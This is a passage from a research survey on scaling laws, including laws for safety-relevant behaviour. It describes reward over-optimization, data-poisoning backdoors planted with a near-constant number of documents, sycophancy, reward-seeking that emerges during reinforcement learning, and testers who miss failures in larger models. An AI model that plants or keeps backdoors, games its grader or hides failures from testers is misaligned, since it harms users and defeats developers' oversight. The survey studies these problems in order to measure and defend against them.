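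(loss − floor) / (final loss − floor)

The curves for different sizes almost coincided, both for models trained on images and for models trained on records of chess games.

The five-constant loss formula explains why. At the best split of compute, the data penalty is always α/β times the size penalty. If r is this ratio, the rescaled curve for a constant learning rate is

(r·x^(−β) + 1) / (r + 1)

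The number of parameters no longer appears. If α and β were both 0.5, for example, then a quarter of the way through training, a model of any size would have 1.5 times its final excess loss.

A collapse tests every point of the curves, while an ordinary fit tests only their ends. It can also fail when the training settings are wrong. When Qiu and colleagues made the training length of the chess models grow as N^1.2 instead of the estimated best N^1.02, the curves separated, although the final losses were only slightly worse. In a different kind of network, using the same learning rate at every width also broke the collapse, even among small models whose final losses were almost identical.

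But rescaling can make curves look more alike than they are, because dividing each curve by its own final value forces them all to meet at the end. Suppose the excess loss of one model falls as x^(−0.3) and that of another as x^(−0.4). After rescaling, the two differ by 26 per cent a tenth of the way through the run, by 7 per cent halfway through, and by only 1 per cent nine-tenths of the way through. The early part of the plot is therefore a better test of whether the curves have the same shape.

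The same division affects the result that Qiu and colleagues call supercollapse. When the learning rate decayed to zero, rescaled curves from models of different sizes differed by less than repeated runs of a single size, in some cases for the last half of training. However, they divided each curve by its final value when comparing sizes but not when measuring the variation between repeated runs. The division removes random differences that persist to the end of a run, which Qiu and colleagues identify as a key reason for the effect. Supercollapse is useful for detecting small faults in a training recipe, but it does not show that model size affects training less than random variation does.

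The loss floor is also adjustable. Qiu and colleagues estimated it from the final losses of the same models, and other values made the collapse worse. They also used these models to estimate the best training lengths. A stricter test would fix the floor and training lengths using small models, then predict the whole loss curve of a much larger one.

Cagnetta and colleagues had less freedom when they rescaled the loss at each context length, because they had already measured the exponents γ and δ. Their curves also collapsed, and separated when they moved either exponent well away from its measured value. They judged this by eye, and for one architecture trained on TinyStories the best collapse came with δ between 0.6 and 0.7, below the measured 0.88 ± 0.06. Lee and Lee had no freedom to choose the factor they used to line up the curves for their ten training algorithms, because they calculated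 each algorithm's gain from its definition. The close overlap of their curves at low learning rates is therefore especially good evidence that the algorithms differ there only in step size.

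## Laws proposed for safety-relevant behaviour

A developer who relies on a wrong law for harmful behaviour may release a model that should have stayed in testing, which is worse than the compute wasted when a scaling law for loss is wrong. Yet the laws proposed so far for such behaviour are mostly based on fewer model sizes than the laws for loss, and only some have passed a held-out test.

### Reward over-optimization

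Developers often train language models to give answers that people prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those judgements, and then optimize the language model to get high scores from it. Beyond some point, further optimization raises the scores but makes the answers worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

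Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated its score as the true reward. They had it choose the better answer in each of 90,000 pairs, and used these choices to train smaller reward models, or proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the true reward.

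They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. They measured how far each method moved the model from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the optimized model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable an answer has become. For best-of-n sampling it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward R followed

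best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly over-optimization reduces it. The peak, where the derivative is zero, is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best-of-n peak would be at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it predicted results well for up to 60,000. This sixtyfold increase raised d only from 2.4 to 3.2, so the test was less severe than it sounds. For reinforcement learning, they tried several formulas and kept the one that fitted and extrapolated best, so some of its success may come from that choice. The formula they kept must fail near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

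α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly as its logarithm, except that α was nearly constant for reinforcement learning. The pattern for the amount of preference data was less clean. For the language model itself, they compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, but two sizes are too few to establish a law.

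The formulas are also not derived from a cause. The simplest candidate is that the proxy's score equals the true reward plus independent noise. If both follow a bell curve, the expected true reward rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the score:

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

This would make the gains smaller than the proxy suggests, but it would never make the true reward fall. The true reward did fall, so there must be another cause or the noise must have a different shape.

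The reinforcement-learning formula has since worked in a related setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

### The amount of preference data

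Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, keep the early part of the 2022 curve, in which the reward rises as the square root of the KL divergence. They also derive a law for the number of preference comparisons, M, from a simple model of choosing the best answer.

Suppose the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of m draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 ln m). A KL budget of K lets the optimizer do about as well as choosing among e^K answers, so its gain is at most σ√(2K). But M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the optimizer knows nothing about the rest. If a share p of all answers is relevant to a given question, the two limits combine into

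gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

The KL budget should therefore grow only as the logarithm of the amount of data. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising K by about 2.3, which in best-of-n sampling means choosing among ten times as many answers.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a true reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies of three sizes, from 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true reward each proxy could reach with up to 8,192 answers. The table gives the R² of four formulas, each with two fitted constants:

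| Proxy and labels | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root, but they barely distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. If those two curves match at both ends of the tested range, they differ by at most about 4 per cent of the total rise. A statistical test favoured √(ln M) for the two larger proxies with exact labels, so the preference for it rests on those comparisons and on the derivation.

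Aouad and colleagues raised M by adding questions, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two questions and the largest 1,000. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied questions. The derivation also does not explain why the true reward falls after its peak, because it assumes the best possible proxy for the data, and optimizing against such a proxy never reduces the expected true reward. The 2022 formulas describe the decline, but its mechanism has not been established. Both studies used a reward model in place of human judges.

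### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Data poisoning means placing malicious documents in the text a model will learn from. It can create a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the text. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would need more malicious documents.

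Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to install a backdoor barely depends on the size of the model or its training set. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. Into the training text they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. For the two smallest sizes, they also trained models on half and twice as much text. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents and never with 100, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

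These results rule out a fixed percentage. At the rate that was enough for the smallest model, the largest would have needed about 5,400 documents instead of 250. The results do not settle whether the number is constant. The threshold lay between 100 and 250 documents at every size, so it changed by at most a factor of 2.5 while the number of parameters, N, rose 22-fold. If the threshold varies as N^k, k is between about −0.3 and 0.3. The threshold for a model with a trillion parameters could therefore differ from that of the largest model tested by a factor of nearly four in either direction. The backdoor's strength and the stage of training at which it appeared were also similar across sizes, which suggests that k is closer to zero than these limits. If training sets grow in proportion to model size, the share of text an attacker must control falls for any k below 1.

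The number of poisoned examples needed could also stay nearly constant because two effects happen to cancel. More clean text might dilute the poison, while larger models might learn from fewer examples. If so, the number would change when developers trained on a different ratio of tokens to parameters. The runs with half and double the text are evidence against strong dilution, but they cover only a fourfold range of that ratio, and many released models use ratios far beyond it.

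Souly and colleagues varied both the behaviour and the stage of training. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests. In each case, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data. But models needed more poisoned examples when many fell in the same batch, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

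The evidence supports a rule that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly depends on model size, but it does not support treating 250 as a constant of neural networks. Before calling the number constant, researchers would have to narrow the threshold to a smaller range than 100 to 250. They would have to do this for several behaviours, in models at least ten times larger, and at the ratios of training tokens to parameters that developers use. They would also need to check which backdoors survive later safety training.

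### Forecasts of rare behaviours

If a behaviour occurs in one response in 100,000, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99 per cent chance of missing it, but it would almost certainly appear over a million queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict such failures from small tests in which none has occurred.

The method starts from the probability p that a given query elicits the behaviour. Even a query that the model almost always refuses has some small p, which researchers can estimate by sampling many responses or calculate from the probabilities the model assigns to a particular output. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the largest p. Let q(n) be the value of p that only one query in n exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough estimate of q(1,000), while the risk in a deployment of 100,000 queries depends on q(100,000).

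Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values, supplies the extrapolation. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, whatever the rest of it looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape for the score −ln(−ln p). The score at q(n) then rises in a straight line with ln n, which is the same as a power law:

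−ln q(n) = c·n^(−k)

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Suppose −ln q is 12 at n = 100 and 9 at n = 1,000. It then falls by a quarter for each further factor of ten:

| Queries n | −ln q(n) | q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.000006 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 6.75 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 5.06 | 0.006 |

The forecast is sensitive to the measured values. If −ln q(1,000) were 8.5 or 9.5 instead of 9, q(100,000) would be 0.014 or 0.003.

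For the main test, Jones and colleagues generated many queries asking for dangerous chemical or biological information. They split the queries into separate sets for fitting and checking, so they checked every forecast against held-out data. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the version of each before fine-tuning. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000.

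The forecasts had an average error of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the remaining 28 per cent were wrong by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. The simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

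Such a forecast assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so it fails if users behave differently or attackers adapt to the model's refusals. It can also miss rare kinds of query. If an especially effective kind makes up one in 50,000 queries, a test of 1,000 will probably contain none, and the ten highest scores will not reflect it. The highest p in a deployment also varies by chance, and no method can remove that variation. The largest checks used 90,000 queries, far fewer than the billions that widely used models answer each day.

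Jones and colleagues' forecasts resemble the power laws that arise from averaging over problems of different difficulty, since both depend on the tail of a distribution. But the forecasts deal with new queries instead of repeated attempts at the same ones. The forecasts' success supports the extrapolation for a given model and source of queries, but not a general value of k, which has to be fitted again each time.

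### Preregistered exponents for the cost of safety training

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) asks whether the effort needed to make a model safe grows faster or slower than the model. For each risk, he defines the burden B as the effort a given method needs to reach a fixed safety target, and models it as B = a·N^α, where N is model scale. He compares this with a budget proportional to N. If α is below 1, the burden takes up a shrinking share of the budget as N grows, even if it rises in absolute terms.

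The preregistered decision rule has a margin of 0.1 on each side of 1:

- If the whole confidence interval for α is below 0.9, scaling helps.
- If it lies between 0.9 and 1.1, safety keeps pace.
- If it is above 1.1, the burden outgrows the budget, which Canale calls alignment debt.
- In all other cases the result is undetermined.

Each study estimates several exponents, so he corrects for the look-elsewhere effect by widening the intervals until there is at least a 95 per cent chance that all of them contain the true values.

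The first study reanalysed public data from Howe and colleagues, who had trained Pythia text classifiers to resist attacks. Canale published his rule and code before examining the outcomes. For a spam filter at eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the compute needed to bring the attack success rate down to 10 per cent grew as N^0.60, with an ordinary 95 per cent interval of 0.42 to 0.78. In the second study, he fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models himself, using one recipe at every size:

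| Risk | Sizes | Exponent α | Widened interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a spam filter | 8 | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Scaling helps |
| False answers (truthfulness) | 7 | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Stated dispositions, such as seeking power | 7 | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated view) | 7 | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
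| Planted backdoor, trigger known | 5 | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger unknown | 5 | Not estimable | – | Undetermined |

The robustness result passed a held-out test: when Canale left out the largest model, the fit predicted that model's cost to within the stated uncertainty. However, Howe and colleagues had trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, which probably raised the small models' costs and lowered the exponent. Among the four smallest sizes, all trained for the same number of rounds, α was 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the unequal training lowered the exponent.

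The truthfulness exponent depends strongly on the choice of target. Before any correction, the smallest Qwen model gave false answers to 53 per cent of questions and the largest to 12 per cent. The target was 10 per cent, so the largest model had almost reached it. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own error rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 (measured in a comparable way) to 0.57, and the verdict became undetermined. A similar check changed the exponent for stated dispositions only slightly, from 0.48 to 0.44.

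Sycophancy shows why researchers should measure how often a fault occurs separately from how many examples it takes to correct. Larger untrained models agreed with the user more often, with the rate rising from 61 to 96 per cent, yet there is no clear sign that correcting this became relatively harder. A single run can also mislead. The one preregistered run at 72 billion parameters needed far more examples than the fit to the smaller models had predicted, but two further runs at that size matched the prediction, meeting the target after 128 to 256 examples. Including them gave an exponent of 0.83, but the result is still undetermined. The 2,000 test items on sycophancy are also far from independent, because they came from only 55 questions.

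When the defender knew the trigger, 128 to 256 training examples removed the backdoor at all five model sizes, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. With an unknown trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples at four of those sizes. Too few runs reached the target to fit an exponent for how the number of examples needed varied with model size. The backdoor was in a frozen adapter that the safety training could not alter, so it may have been unusually persistent.

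Canale then preregistered a repeat of two of the measurements on five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The exponents were −0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for dispositions, and both verdicts held. But without the smallest model, the exponent for dispositions rose to 0.85, and its interval extended to 1.20. Preregistration prevented him from choosing a convenient rule after seeing the results, but it could not reduce the smallest model's large influence on this exponent.

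### Why fits to small models can be too low

Suppose the total burden is a sum of power laws, one for each kind of failure. On logarithmic axes, the slope at model size N is the average of the separate exponents, weighted by each term's share of the total. As N grows, the terms with larger exponents take up a larger share, so the slope rises unless all the exponents are equal. Canale proves that the slope's rate of increase with ln N is exactly the weighted variance of the exponents. If the exponents differ, a straight line fitted to small models underestimates the burden at every larger size.

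Take a burden with two terms, where x is the number of parameters in billions:

B = 100·x^0.5 + x^1.5

| x | First term | Second term | Total | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 316 | 32 | 348 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3,162 | 31,623 | 34,785 | 1.41 |

A line through the totals at x = 1 and x = 10 has a slope of 0.54 and differs from the true curve between them by only about 2 per cent. A researcher would conclude from this line that scaling helps. But at x = 1,000 the line predicts a burden of about 4,100, while the true value is more than eight times higher and growing faster than the budget.

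The Qwen2.5 results show some of this upward bend. Over all seven sizes, the exponent was 0.48 for dispositions and −0.05 for truthfulness. From 3 billion parameters upward, the exponents were 0.71 and 0.18. The conclusion that scaling helps therefore fits the whole range better than its upper end.

The proof holds only if every term is positive and keeps a fixed exponent. If one kind of failure levels off or disappears in larger models, a fit to small models can overestimate the burden. The loss formula with a constant floor bends upward in the same way, because a constant is a power law with an exponent of zero.

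### Selection during reinforcement learning

A law's derivation can show which measured quantities should change the outcome. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer such an account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning (RL). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures responsible. They report that it held across several RL pipelines and models.

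A related tool, the Price equation from evolutionary biology, shows how such a prediction works. Suppose a share π of a model's responses has a trait, and these responses earn g more reward on average than the others. If training multiplies the probability of each response by 1 + η × (its reward − the average reward), the share with the trait changes by

η·π(1 − π)·g

With η = 0.1 and g = 0.5, a trait present in half the responses would gain 1.25 percentage points in one step, a trait present in 1 per cent would gain 0.05 points, and a trait that never appears would gain nothing. Under the formula, a trait can spread without being rewarded itself if it tends to occur in responses that receive higher reward.

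*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this by intervention in a simulated model with a fixed list of actions. The reward depended only on a hidden measure of quality and stayed the same while the experimenters varied the correlation between quality and an unrewarded trait. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. The predicted curve overlapped the observed one.

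The agreement is unsurprising in a simulation of this kind, because the Price equation does little more than calculate the change in the trait from the rewards and the change in each response's probability. Forecasting is harder, because g can change as the model does. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attempted to forecast the behaviour of language models. It measured how common each behaviour was before RL began and how much advantage the reward gave that behaviour, then combined the two measurements using one constant for the whole training recipe. The combination predicted later behaviour better than the starting frequency alone. The report compares predictions with outcomes over 318 training runs, a large number for this field, but all the runs come from one model's development.

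The framework of van der Weij and colleagues predicts that more varied training at fixed compute favours reward-seeking, in which a model aims at whatever its grader rewards instead of at the intended task, because that strategy works across many environments. *Physics of RL*, which presents an earlier toy model, reaches the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still prevail if the training is more varied, and the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes. Researchers could test the prediction by publishing the expected result for each of several numbers of environments, then training a copy of one model on each number with the same compute.

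There is little direct evidence on reward-seeking so far. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) examined four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3. Later checkpoints sided more with what they had learned their grader wanted. Four points from one run support a trend in that run, but they cannot determine the shape of a law. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. A selection theory could explain the difference if reward-seeking was rarer in Olmo at the start or if Olmo's training was less varied. The difference would support the theory only if someone measured both quantities and found what the theory requires.

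### Few sizes, changing methods and missed failures

According to Canale, most earlier claims about how risks change with scale rest on comparisons of two to five model sizes from one family. He calculates that with five sizes spread evenly over a hundredfold range, the 95 per cent interval for an exponent extends 0.87σ in each direction, where σ is the scatter in the logarithm of the cost. To know the exponent to within 0.1, a researcher must measure the cost at each size to within about 11 per cent. In the spam-filter study the scatter was 0.59, a factor of 1.8. Repeating runs reduces only the scatter due to chance, not the scatter due to real differences between sizes, such as changes in architecture.

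Safety methods also change faster than the basic method of training models to predict text. An exponent applies to a particular combination of risk, method and test, so a new training method can make an old law irrelevant without proving it wrong. When Howe and colleagues trained classifiers against a weaker kind of attack, none reached the 10 per cent target at any size, so there was no exponent to estimate. Many safety tests also score fixed sets of questions, so they have the same weaknesses as other task scores.

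The hardest problem is that testers may miss failures, and may miss a larger share of them in larger models. Suppose the true number of failures grows in proportion to model size N, while the share that testers find falls as N^(−0.15). The number they find then grows as N^0.85, and if they measured that exponent precisely enough, they would wrongly conclude that scaling helps. The fit would not reveal the error, because the product of two power laws is also a power law. Held-out predictions would also succeed, because the same failures would be missing from the new data.

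Canale recommends planting known failures in models of every size and recording what share the testers find. This would give the missing exponent directly. The method works only to the extent that planted failures resemble natural ones, which may be harder to find.
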